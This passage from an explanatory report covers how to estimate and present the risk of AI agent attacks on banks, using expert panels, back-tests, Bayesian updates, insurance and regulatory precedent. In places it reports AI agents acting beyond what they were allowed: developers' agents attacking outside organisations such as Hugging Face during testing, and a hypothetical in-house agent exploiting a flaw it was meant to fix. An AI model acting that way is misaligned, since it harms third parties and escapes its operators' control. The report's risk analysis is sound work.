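Repeating the whole exercise with a second panel takes more work. Someone else should recruit the panel, run it and compile its dossier, or the two panels may share the first organiser's mistakes. Some difference between the two results is normal. Suppose that individual estimates typically lie within a factor of four of the median (one standard deviation on a logarithmic scale), and that each panel of eight reports its geometric mean. Two panels drawn from the same pool of experts will then differ by less than a factor of two about two thirds of the time, and by less than a factor of four about 95% of the time.

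Answers of 4% and 1.5% would therefore be unremarkable, but answers of 4% and 0.2% would mean the result depends on who took part or how the organisers ran the panel. Close agreement would be reassuring, but Lorenz and Fritz treat it only as supporting evidence, because experts can share errors.

### Predicting something that can be checked

In a proxy test, the analyst uses the method to estimate a related quantity whose true value is available but unknown to the panel. This tests the whole method, including how the analyst splits up the event and multiplies the answers, while seed questions test only the experts.

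For the bank, the obvious proxy is losses to human criminals. In this example, there were 12 in 1,000 bank-years. Experts who haven't seen that record could estimate the number of attempts by human criminals, the chance that an attempt gains access and the chance that access costs the bank $1 million. If the method gives a 90% range of 0.03 to 0.08 losses per bank per year, it implies 30 to 80 losses in 1,000 bank-years, well above the actual 12. The analyst should find the error before using the same method for AI agents.

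A range that includes 0.012 would show that the method can work for criminals whose habits the experts know well, but not that it works for agents. The analyst can make the test harder by adding a proxy that changed quickly, such as the number of ransomware attacks in the year after criminals began renting out ready-made kits.

### Back-testing and leakage

In a back-test, the analyst runs the method as if on a past date, using only the information available then, and compares the result with what happened. For example, the public tracker of AI attacks lists 13 attacks in 2025 in which the AI did some of the work itself. An analyst who assumed on 1 January 2026 that attacks would continue at that rate would have given a 90% range of about 7 to 19 for the year, far below the 79 such attacks listed for 2026 up to 17 November.

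Even this simple test has a flaw, because some of the 13 attacks may have become known only during 2026. *Pitfalls in Evaluating Language Model Forecasters* (Paleka, Goel and colleagues, 2025) mentions a similar problem in finance. Enron drastically revised its 1998–2001 earnings in 2002, and many databases no longer show the original figures. To avoid this problem, an analyst needs a copy of the data as it stood on the test date.

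Experts' estimates are harder to test on past events because people can't forget what happened. An expert who knows that OpenAI's agents attacked Hugging Face in July 2026 can't estimate the chance of it as if it were still June. Analysts also benefit from hindsight if they try ten versions of a method and keep the one that fits the past best. They can avoid both problems by using forecasts that experts wrote down at the time and by choosing the method before looking at the outcomes.

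Language models whose training ended before the outcome seem to offer a way around hindsight, but Paleka and colleagues describe several ways for the answer to leak:

- **The choice of question.** In 2021, someone could reasonably have asked whether Queen Elizabeth II would live to 100. A model that knows it is taking a back-test in 2025 can work out that the answer is no, because she would have turned 100 in 2026. At least 3.8% of the questions in one published set and 10% in another gave away their answers like this.
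- **The search engine.** A page dated January 2024 mentioned that year's Nobel Peace Prize, which the committee announced in October. A search for "jan 6" limited to the years before 2020 returned pages about US politics, although the date became famous only in 2021.
- **The training date.** A version of GPT-4o with an official cutoff of October 2023 gave the date of a meeting in November once the researchers told it that its cutoff was later. It may have guessed, since newspapers had already discussed the visit.

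Telling a model to ignore later events doesn't solve the problem of leakage. According to *All Leaks Count, Some Count More* (2026), models can't reliably identify which of their knowledge dates from after the cutoff. *TEMPO* (2026) describes a training method that cut leakage from 2–13% to 0.6–3.7% on three kinds of prediction.

Even a small leak can greatly improve a forecast's score. Zhang and Stadie (2026), in *Temporal Leakage in LLM Backtesting*, model a leak as moving the forecast a fraction w of the way towards the true outcome, which multiplies the Brier penalty by (1 − w)². Suppose the forecast without a leak was 4% for an event that happened. With w = 0.5, the forecast becomes 52% and the penalty falls from 0.92 to 0.23, which is three quarters of the improvement a full leak would give. The effect is largest for surprising events with heavy news coverage, such as the attack on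 Hugging Face.

The usual check for leakage is whether a model scores better on questions from before its training cutoff than on later ones. Zhang and Stadie show that scores alone can't establish whether leakage occurred. Four of five leading models did better on older questions even when every question had resolved after their training ended, because models know more about the months close to their cutoff. Zhang and Stadie suggest comparing the model with a similar one whose training ended before the whole test period. If accuracy falls by the same amount in both as the questions get later, there is no sign of leakage.

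A clean back-test shows that the method would have worked in the past. For AI agent attacks, the past record covers only a year or two, and few criminals had capable agents for most of that time.

### Forecasts written down in advance

If an estimate is recorded before the event, the outcome can't have leaked into it. Earthquake researchers have tested forecasts this way for two decades. *Assessment of Point Process Models for Earthquake Forecasting* (2013) describes a competition to forecast earthquakes in California from 2006 to 2011 using only data from before 2006. The scientists submitted the number of earthquakes they expected in each of many fixed combinations of place, time and magnitude. The competition grew into an international project that supplies the data and publishes the rules for judging, so the scientists don't evaluate their own forecasts.

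The drawback is that testing can take years. In Italy, the same project began testing eighteen five-year and ten-year forecasts in August 2009, and *Retrospective Evaluation of the Five-Year and Ten-Year CSEP-Italy Earthquake Forecasts* (2010) discusses the trade-off between robust results and the length of the experiment. The bank can't wait ten years, because agents will have changed completely by then. It can gather evidence faster by also forecasting precursors and by counting events at many banks.

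The bank's model, with 4 attempts a year and a 5% chance of access, implies these forecasts for the first half of 2027:

| What the analyst forecasts | Expected number | Re-estimate if the count is | Source |
|---|---|---|---|
| Serious attempts by agents on the bank | 2 | 5 or more | The bank's logs, after an outside firm reviews them in July |
| Agents' intrusions at 100 similar banks | 10 | Below 5 or above 15 | Confidential reports to an industry group by 30 September |
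| Losses of at least $1 million at those banks | 2 | 5 or more | The same reports |

If the forecasts are right and incidents are independent, each upper limit has about a 5% chance of raising a false alarm. If the true rate of intrusions is twice the forecast, the count will exceed 15 about 84% of the time. Losses would also double, but would reach five only 37% of the time. An analyst who counts intrusions will therefore notice much sooner that agents are getting in more often, but won't notice that each intrusion has become more costly. The analyst should also decide beforehand how to count a single flaw that lets agents into 15 banks in one week.

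The bank also needs to choose its scoring rule in advance. *Enhancing the statistical evaluation of earthquake forecasts* (2024) explains that the earthquake project's standard tests rely on a form of the logarithmic score. The bank can use the same score to compare its model with a simple rival, such as repeating the last count. Suppose there were 5 intrusions in the previous six months and 14 in this one. If the model gave a Poisson forecast centred on 10, its penalty would be 3.0, compared with 7.7 for the rival's Poisson forecast centred on 5.

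A trigger can be a single event, such as the first confirmed theft of more than $1 million from any bank by a criminal's AI agent. It can also be the absence of a predicted event. *A Methodology for Quantitative AI Risk Modeling* suggests a review if a model predicts a tenfold rise in damage but yearly figures show no effect.

*a case for nuanced risk assessment*, a post by a product manager at the forecasting site Metaculus, also recommends recording how much one would change an estimate if a given event occurred. This can reveal that a set of estimates is inconsistent before the event happens. In the post's example, someone puts the chance that AI destroys humanity at about 1 in a million, but would raise it to 1 in 1,000 after an AI-enabled cyberattack that shut down the US power grid for a day. The same person gives such an attack a 1% chance. A 1% chance of a 1 in 1,000 risk is already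 1 in 100,000, ten times the original estimate.

### A year of evidence from 100 banks

When the results arrive, the analyst can update the estimate with the gamma-Poisson formula. Suppose the estimate is an annual rate of 0.02, roughly the geometric mean of 0.04 from the decomposition and 0.012 from human intrusions. Nuclear safety analysts often use a starting belief that keeps the average but assumes little else. *Minimally Informative Prior Distributions for PSA* (Kelly, Youngblood and Vedros, 2010) gives this starting belief a shape of 0.5 and an exposure of 1/(2 × mean), which here is 25 bank-years. Its 90% range is very wide, from 0.0001 to 0.077.

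If 100 similar banks suffer three such losses in a year, the new average is (0.5 + 3) / (25 + 100) = 0.028, with a 90% range of 0.009 to 0.056. If they suffer none, it is 0.5 / 125 = 0.004, with a 90% range of 0.00002 to 0.015.

Neither result would show that the original estimate was wrong. Under the starting belief, there was a 45% chance of no losses among the 100 banks and a 27% chance of three or more. The analyst would have needed to see at least nine losses to get a result they had considered less than 5% likely.

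Under-reporting makes a large difference to these figures, since it shrinks the exposure that the 100 bank-years represent.

| Share of losses that banks report | Annual rate after three reported losses | Annual rate after none |
|---|---|---|
| All | 0.028 | 0.004 |
| Half | 0.047 | 0.007 |
| One in five | 0.078 | 0.011 |

The same three reports could therefore mean a 2.8% or a 7.5% chance of a loss in the next year. A quiet year is also less reassuring when few banks report. Errors can also make the estimate too high. If a person and not an agent carried out one of the three attacks, the rate is 2.5 / 125 = 0.02, the same as the starting rate.

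Kelly and colleagues warn that this kind of starting belief changes slowly when it conflicts with a small amount of data. In their example, analysts expect a pump to fail once in 1,000 starts. Even if it failed in 25 of its next 50 starts, the updated failure rate would be only about 5%, because the starting belief gives almost no probability to such high rates. This is less of a problem for the bank with 100 peers, because their exposure is four times that of the starting belief. With only ten peers and three losses, the updated rate would be 3.5 / 35 = 0.10, a third of the observed 0.30. One remedy is to mix in a second distribution that gives some probability to a much worse situation, such as criminals gaining cheap and capable agents.

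### Whether an untestable number is a probability

Some people think an estimate that nobody can test shouldn't be called a probability. In *AI existential risk probabilities are too unreliable to inform policy*, Narayanan and Kapoor argue that a forecaster can justify a number by pointing to similar past cases or to a trustworthy model of the causes. They call a number that has neither "feelings dressed up as numbers". They are writing about governments that might restrict AI because of estimates of the risk of human extinction, and they accept that forecasts may help companies make their own decisions.

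Narayanan and Kapoor also doubt that a good track record can justify such a number. They compare a perfect forecaster with one who gives the same forecasts but never goes below 1%. If the true probabilities are spread evenly from 0% to 100%, identifying the better forecaster would take around a hundred million forecasts with the logarithmic score and a trillion with the Brier score. The figures are this high because only one question in a hundred has a true probability below 1%. If every question had a true probability of 0.1%, about 500 forecasts would be enough. But there aren't 500 rare, independent events similar to AI-caused extinction, so their objection holds for that risk.

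One reply is that decisions imply a probability even when nobody states one. Suppose a defence costs $50,000 a year and would prevent every loss of this kind, and that these losses average $3 million each. If the directors judge it by expected cost, refusing to buy it makes sense only if they expect fewer than 50,000 / 3,000,000 = 0.017 such losses a year.

Astral Codex Ten's *In Continued Defense Of Non-Frequentist Probabilities* argues that numbers are clearer than words such as "unlikely", and that a probability doesn't have to convey how much evidence supports it. For example, a fair coin and a coin with an unknown bias both have a 50% chance of landing heads. Anyone who wants to know how much evidence supports the number can ask.

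The reply shows that a number is useful, but not that it is accurate. The bank's directors should also ask how much evidence supports the number, because an estimate of 0.02 based on 25 bank-years can change much more in a year than one based on 2,500.

A range or a bound is often a good compromise. *A Methodology for Quantitative AI Risk Modeling* mentions a proposal to use bands that span orders of magnitude, and notes that the lack of biological attacks in recent years sets an upper limit on their rate. Narayanan and Kapoor want policies that make sense across a range of estimates. But a range based only on expert opinion is no easier to test than a single number, and experts tend to make their ranges too narrow.

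The bank's methods gave annual rates from 0.003 to 0.04, or expected losses of $9,000 to $120,000 a year. Whichever rate is right, a defence that would prevent all of these losses is worth buying at $5,000 a year and not at $200,000. At $50,000, the decision depends on the rate, so better evidence is worth paying for. Three losses in a year among the 100 banks would put the average rate above 0.017, the rate at which the defence pays for itself. A year with no reported losses would put it below, even if banks reported only one loss in five.

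## Presenting estimates to boards and regulators

The bank's directors will see a page or two, not the spreadsheets and questionnaires behind the estimate. If they see only "4%" or "low risk", they can't tell whether the analyst counted a hundred losses or asked one consultant. They need the evidence, the doubts and the decision on the same page as the number.

### A paper for the bank's directors

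The example below is invented. It uses the annual rate of 0.02 that the analyst reached by combining the decomposition with the record of human intrusions.

| Item | Entry |
|---|---|
| Decision | Whether to spend $40,000 a year on overnight monitoring of payments |
| Event | An intrusion by outsiders, in which an AI agent chose and carried out more than half of the steps, costs this bank at least $1 million (definitions in the appendix) |
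| Period | 1 January to 31 December 2027 |
| Estimate | A 2% chance, or 1 in 50. At $3 million per loss, the expected cost is $60,000 a year |
| 90% range | 0.01% to 7% |
| Evidence | This bank has never had such a loss. Human criminals caused 12 losses of this size in 1,000 bank-years, which suggests 1.2%. Eight experts' estimates of attempts, access and payment checks suggest 3.9% |
| Experts | Names, employers and financial interests are in the appendix. All eight have equal weight |
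| Dissent | One expert expects 0.20 losses a year, an 18% chance, because a criminal group already sells an agent built for payment systems |
| Tests passed | The experts' answers are consistent with each other, and a second wording gave similar results |
| Tests failed | For human criminals, the experts' method predicted 30 to 80 losses where there had been 12. The analyst has not found the cause |
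| Tests not done | Nobody has repeated the exercise with a second panel |
| What would change the estimate | Five serious attempts on the bank by July, more than 15 intrusions at 100 similar banks, or a confirmed theft of this kind at any bank |
| Revisions | October 2026: 3.9%. December 2026: 2%, after the analyst added the record of human intrusions |

The failed test could reverse the decision here, though analysts will be tempted to leave it out. The midpoint of the 30 to 80 range is about four times the true count. If the experts' method also overestimates by a factor of four for AI agents, their estimate of 0.04 becomes 0.01, and combining that with 0.012 gives 0.011 losses a year. The monitoring would then cost more than it saves. The error may not carry over from people to agents, so the directors should see the estimate with and without this correction.

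The dissenting expert's estimate of 0.20 also matters, because it lies far outside the 90% range. Giving it an eighth of the weight would raise the rate from 0.02 to 0.0425. A dissenting estimate of 0.001 with the same weight would lower the rate only to 0.018.

If the analyst borrows figures from a published model, the paper should include any warning that came with them, such as SaferAI's advice against using its exact numbers for decisions.

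### The loss exceedance curve

Insurers and risk managers use a loss exceedance curve to show how likely losses of different sizes are. The horizontal axis is the size of the loss, and the vertical axis is the chance of a larger loss within the year, so the curve falls from left to right. Directors can read the chance of losing more than $10 million from the curve, but they can't work it out from a single estimate such as a 2% chance of losing "at least $1 million".

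To draw one, the analyst needs the annual rate r and the share of losses above each size x:

chance of at least one loss above x = 1 − exp(−r × share of losses above x)

Suppose the share of losses above x million dollars is x^−1.5. This is a Pareto curve, a common choice when a few losses are much larger than the rest, and it gives the bank's average of $3 million per loss.

| Loss greater than | Share of losses | Chance at the low end (r = 0.0001) | Chance at the average (r = 0.02) | Chance at the high end (r = 0.077) |
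|---|---|---|---|---|
| $1 million | 100% | 0.01% | 2.0% | 7.4% |
| $2 million | 35% | Under 0.01% | 0.70% | 2.7% |
| $5 million | 9% | Under 0.01% | 0.18% | 0.69% |
| $10 million | 3% | Under 0.01% | 0.06% | 0.24% |

The analyst should draw all three curves, because a single curve could be mistaken for a measurement. The right-hand end is the least certain part, since it depends on the assumed shape of the loss distribution as well as the rate. For example, if one loss in ten exceeded $10 million, as in the earlier simulation, the chance of such a loss at the average rate would be 0.2% instead of 0.06%.

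### Whether the range changes the decision

A wide range is harmless if the directors would make the same choice at both ends. To check, the analyst divides each option's annual cost by its average saving per loss, which gives its break-even rate:

| Option | Annual cost | Average saving per loss | Break-even rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Add overnight monitoring, which stops 80% of these losses | $40,000 | $2.4 million | 0.017 |
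| Buy insurance for the part of a loss between $1 million and $10 million | $60,000 | $1.37 million | 0.044 |
| Take the bank's own AI agents off the payment system, which closes the route behind a quarter of these losses | $300,000 | $0.75 million | 0.40 |

**Restricting the bank's own agents** isn't worth $300,000 at any of the rates in the range, or even at the dissenter's 0.20, so more research on AI agent attacks is unlikely to change that decision. The restriction might still be worthwhile as protection against unsanctioned actions by those agents, but that needs a separate estimate.

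At the average incident rate, monitoring saves $48,000 a year and costs $40,000, so directors who want the lowest expected cost should buy it. But under the analyst's distribution, there is a 64% chance that the true rate is too low for monitoring to pay for itself. The possibility of a very high rate raises the average above most of the likely values. A director who asks only whether monitoring will "probably" pay for itself would therefore turn down a good purchase. Because the case is close, a one-year contract is better than a five-year one.

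**Insurance** would pay back only about $27,000 a year on average for a $60,000 premium. Banks buy insurance anyway, because one large loss can do more harm than many small premiums. The directors can use the exceedance curve to decide. Suppose they will accept at most a 0.5% chance a year of an uninsured loss above $5 million. The chance is 0.18% at the average rate and 0.69% at the high end, and it reaches their limit at a rate of 0.056. The analyst's distribution gives a 9% chance that the rate is higher than that. Very cautious directors might buy the cover because of that 9% chance, while others could wait for the July review.

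### What insurers have changed in 2026

Cover is useful only if the policy pays for this kind of attack. Rooprai and Saini report that insurers including MSIG, QBE and Beazley are reviewing their policies, and that most of the industry is clarifying how existing wording applies to AI rather than adding exclusions. QBE says its cyber policies still cover a conventional cyber incident if AI caused it. A theft by outsiders, like the one the bank fears, should qualify.

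Losses caused by a company's own agents are harder to classify because most policies assume a specific security event, such as unauthorised access. An agent with permission to fix security flaws could instead exploit one and expose customers' data, with no outside attacker and perhaps no unauthorised access at the start. *What the Gemini and Claude hacking incidents mean for cyber insurers* (Recamara, 2026) cites an industry report which found that most of insurers' exposure to AI agents is in policies not designed for autonomous systems.

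Parts of the industry are discussing narrower exclusions. One would exclude events in which a single AI model contributes to losses at many organisations. If such events made up 30% of the bank's expected insured losses, this exclusion would cut the average payout from $27,000 to $19,000 a year. Another possible exclusion concerns losses from agents that work as designed but make a costly decision. Some insurers may not treat these as cyber losses at all.

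Public statements about how often losses will occur are much vaguer. In July, just after OpenAI disclosed the attack on Hugging Face, Snape (2026) reported experts' warnings that agentic AI attacks could make cyber claims more frequent. In November, Underhill (2026) reported that the cyber insurer Coalition expects AI attacks to increase claims and possibly premiums. The insurance broker Aon forecast that nearly 20% of cyberattacks will involve generative AI by 2027. Twenty percent of the 0.012 losses a year from human criminals is 0.0024, about a tenth of the estimate in the board paper. But an attack can "involve" AI if a criminal uses a chatbot to write one email, and AI may also increase the total number of attacks.

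These companies have a commercial interest in what they say. Warnings help sell cover and justify higher premiums, while assurances that existing policies still apply encourage customers to renew them.

A quoted price is better evidence of what an insurer believes. If the insurer expects to pay out 60% of the bank's $60,000 premium in claims, it must be assuming about 36,000 / 1,370,000 = 0.026 losses a year. The bank can ask its broker what rate the insurer used, though nobody may have estimated one.

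### Questions for the analyst

A director or a bank supervisor doesn't need to know any statistics to find the weak points of an estimate.

| Question | A worrying answer |
|---|---|
| What counts as the event, and who decides? | "Any major AI attack" |
| How many events is this based on, and out of how many bank-years? | A count with no exposure |
| Who gave the estimates, and what do their employers sell? | "Leading industry experts" |
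| Who disagreed most, and why? | "The panel was unanimous" |
| Which tests did the estimate fail? | "None", when nobody ran any |
| What was the last estimate, and what changed it? | Nobody kept a copy |
| At what number would you recommend something different? | The analyst has not worked one out |

An estimate of 3.92% is falsely precise because it implies that the analyst can distinguish it from 3.95%. Changing the number of attempts from 4 to 4.5 a year would raise the estimate to 4.4%, so the evidence supports only "about 4%".

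A range can also be too narrow for the evidence. To see how many events would justify a 90% range, take half its width as a share of the estimate, h, and calculate:

events needed ≈ (1.645 / h)²

For "4%, with a range of 3% to 5%", h is 0.25 and the answer is 43 losses. At 4% a year, observing that many would take more than 1,000 bank-years. An analyst who has seen no AI agent losses would need other very strong evidence for such a range, and a panel's agreement isn't enough.

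An analyst can keep individual answers anonymous and still disclose who was on the panel. If even the directors don't know who the experts were, nobody can check for conflicts of interest.

The revision record should give the date of each change, the old and new numbers, and the reason. An estimate that fell just after the finance department rejected a budget request needs a good explanation. An estimate that stayed at exactly 4% throughout 2026 is also suspicious, given how much happened that year.

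### How nuclear regulators came to accept expert estimates

The US Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) has decades of experience with frequency estimates that rely partly on expert judgment. Its report *Severe Accident Risks*, better known as NUREG-1150, estimated the risk from accidents at five American nuclear plants. NRC staff told the commissioners in a briefing on the draft that the need for peer review had drawn substantial criticism, including from the agency's own advisory committee.

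The researchers responded by making the process more formal. *Expert Opinion in Risk Analysis* (Hora and Iman, 1989) lists the principles they adopted, including choosing experts with diverse opinions, training them to avoid common biases and documenting the results fully. In June 1989 the NRC published a second draft for review and appointed a committee under Herbert Kouts to judge whether it was adequate. *Use of expert judgment in NUREG-1150* describes the formal process as one of the study's major contributions.

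The agency later used the approach for large pipe breaks, which are so rare that counting them gives little information. In 2004, an NRC advisory committee reviewed a draft report of experts' estimates of how often such breaks would occur. The estimates were to provide the technical basis for choosing a break size for the regulations. An outside laboratory also reviewed the draft (Brothers (2005), in *Review for the Nuclear Regulatory Commission of the Draft NUREG Report*). In the agency's current staff guidance, Xing and Morrow recognise a need for expert judgement where data are sparse or don't apply, or where an issue is too uncertain or too complex to model accurately.

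The most developed rules are for estimating earthquake hazard. In 1997 the NRC published the recommendations of the Senior Seismic Hazard Analysis Committee (SSHAC), which had spent four years studying how to use experts in these estimates. The NRC's latest guidelines require every SSHAC study to define each participant's role, evaluate all the relevant data and models, combine them into a model that includes the uncertainty, and document the work well enough for others to reproduce it. Independent reviewers must also follow the study from beginning to end.

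Studies come in four levels. Level 1 is the simplest, and Level 4 has the most participants and the most interaction between them. All four aim to represent the full range of interpretations that the evidence can support. Studies at higher levels are more likely to achieve this, so the choice depends on how much assurance the regulator needs. A study that replaces an old one for a critical nuclear facility should be at Level 3 or 4.

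In participatory peer review, reviewers are involved throughout the study. They can catch problems that a reviewer brought in at the end would find too late to fix, such as an expert panel with no insurers or a question that half the experts misread. The review is complete only when the reviewers have issued a closure letter, which records whether the study considered the relevant evidence without bias.

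SSHAC also has a procedure for updating estimates. When new evidence appears, a team carries out a small Level 1 study and compares it with the existing study. The team may then replace the existing study, revise one part of it, adapt a regional study to a particular site, correct an error or change nothing.

The bank could copy much of this cheaply by having one outside reviewer read the questions before the experts see them, listen to the discussion, and write a one-page closure letter for the directors. But the bank will need the updating procedure much more often than a power plant does, because earthquake hazard changes slowly, while a study of AI agents may be out of date within months.

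### Food safety, insurance and banking

The European Food Safety Authority lets its scientists choose between SHELF, Cooke's classical model and a version of Delphi, all described in its 2014 guidance on expert elicitation. In its 2018 guidance on uncertainty, the authority asks scientists to express their overall uncertainty as a probability or range wherever they can, and it attaches fixed ranges to terms such as "extremely unlikely", which means 1% to 5%. The bank's 2% falls in that band, although at that probability two banks in every 100 would be expected to have such a loss. The lowest band covers everything below 1%, so 1 in 200 and 1 in a million get the same label.

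Solvency II, the EU's rulebook for insurers, accepts expert judgement as a basis for capital calculations. Insurers must hold enough capital to survive all but the worst year in 200, and few have 200 years of relevant data. The detailed rules require assumptions to be based on the expertise of people with relevant knowledge and experience of the risks. The insurer must also tell the internal users of an assumption how reliable it is and what its limitations are. A director at an insurer therefore has a legal basis for requesting most of what the board paper contains.

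Under the Advanced Measurement Approach, banking regulators let banks use their own models to set their minimum capital for operational risk, which includes fraud, cyberattacks and system failures. The models had to estimate the loss that a bank had only a 1 in 1,000 chance of exceeding in a year. They combined loss records with scenarios that relied heavily on expert judgement.

The Basel Committee, which sets international standards for bank regulation, proposed in *Standardised Measurement Approach for operational risk* (2016) to abolish the approach that let banks use their own models of operational risk. It had found that the approach was inherently complex, that banks modelled their risks in too many different ways for their results to be easily compared, and that confidence in their capital ratios had suffered.

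In the bank example, the analyst's three methods gave rates of 0.003, 0.012 and 0.04 losses a year. With the same Pareto curve for the size of losses, the 1-in-1,000 loss is $2.1 million, $5.2 million and $12 million respectively. Three identical banks could therefore defend very different amounts of capital, and each would have a financial reason to prefer the lowest.

The replacement is a single formula based on a bank's financial statements and past losses. The committee finalised the change in December 2017 but let each country decide how far to use past losses, according to ORX's *Basel III SMA implementation tracker*. Critics of the proposal argued that the formula would be unstable and insensitive to risk. It also can't respond to a new kind of crime until that crime causes losses. *Op risk modelling to survive move to SMA* reports that banks planned to reuse the old models for Pillar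 2, the part of the rules that covers risks beyond the standard minimum.

The committee's reasons don't apply to the bank's decision about monitoring, because the directors don't need to compare their estimate with anyone else's and gain nothing from a low one. They apply whenever a company's own estimate determines how strictly a regulator treats it. The nuclear rules deal with that problem by requiring independent review and documentation that others can check. The Basel Committee could have required the same of banks instead of abandoning their models, but that would have been expensive across hundreds of banks, each with thousands of possible losses.

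### What the law requires now

AI developers are in a similar position to the banks because they estimate the risks of models they want to sell. The EU's AI Act requires companies with the most advanced general-purpose models to assess and mitigate systemic risks. Most of these companies have signed the AI Office's *Code of Practice* (2025), a voluntary way to demonstrate compliance, although following it isn't conclusive proof.

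Under the code, signatories must "estimate the probability and severity of harm" for each systemic risk, using state-of-the-art methods. They can draw on incident databases, forecasts and expert panels. They can express the estimate as a probability distribution, a table of percentages and amounts in euros, or a single word such as "moderate".

Several other duties resemble entries in the bank's board paper:

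- The developer must add a safety margin that allows for uncertainty, including how accurate similar assessments have been in the past.
- Its report to the AI Office must justify why the risk is acceptable and describe the foreseeable conditions under which that justification would fail.
- It must estimate when it will have a model that exceeds the highest risk tier its models have reached so far, and explain the assumptions and uncertainties.
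- It must record how and why it has changed its safety framework, and review the framework at least once a year.

The code has no equivalent of the row for dissenting experts, and a developer can meet the estimation duty without giving an interval. Two developers can also call the same risk "moderate" and mean probabilities that differ by a factor of 100. The same lack of comparability led the Basel Committee to abandon banks' models. The risk tiers don't solve this, because the code defines them mainly by what a model can do. Jackson and colleagues found that many developers' cyber thresholds rely only on capability tests and have little connection to evidence about real attacks.

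Touzet and colleagues suggest a stricter system in which developers model the risks, independent experts audit the models, and regulators compare the results with limits set in advance. They also found that all five industries they studied, including nuclear power and aviation, combine probabilities with firm guarantees against the worst events. Nobody can yet give such guarantees for AI models.

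The European Commission has been able to enforce the rules for these models since 2 August 2026. It can demand information, test a model, require a developer to reduce risks, and restrict or recall a model. Fines can reach €15 million or 3% of worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher (WSGR, *EU AI Act Enforcement Phase Begins*, 2026). The Commission can fine a developer just for refusing a request for information, according to The Next Web's *The EU can now inspect AI models, block market access*. The Commission says it prefers to begin with technical discussions.

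Checking the developers' estimates takes skilled staff, and the AI Office may not have enough. Lawfare's *How Much Power Does the EU AI Office Actually Have?* cites a report by the think tank Pour Demain that found the office's planned staff and budget inadequate and recommended at least 160 people for this work by 2030. CADE's *EU GPAI taskforce discusses systemic risks and copyright transparency* reports that in July the office discussed with signatories how data on the real-world use of models could improve risk assessments.

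Financial firms in the EU have separate duties under the Digital Operational Resilience Act, which has applied since January 2025. The act makes a firm's board responsible for technology risk. The firm must set a tolerance for that risk, review its risk scenarios at least once a year and report major incidents to its supervisor. The detailed rules call for indicators of likelihood and impact, but these can be qualitative. An EU bank must therefore consider AI agent attacks if they are a relevant threat, but it can describe their likelihood in words.

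It is still unclear how far the AI Act's duties extend to models under test. The Commission asked OpenAI and Anthropic in October about their agents' attacks on outside organisations, and on 6 December Stanciuc reported that the Commission was still assessing their replies. People familiar with the matter said that the incidents could count as a failure to assess risk during internal research. But the act exempts research, and legal experts doubt that its duties extend to such work. The voluntary code covers a model's whole life, including development. If the exemption applies, developers would have no duty under the act to estimate the risk of the tests in which the best-documented unsanctioned agent actions took place.
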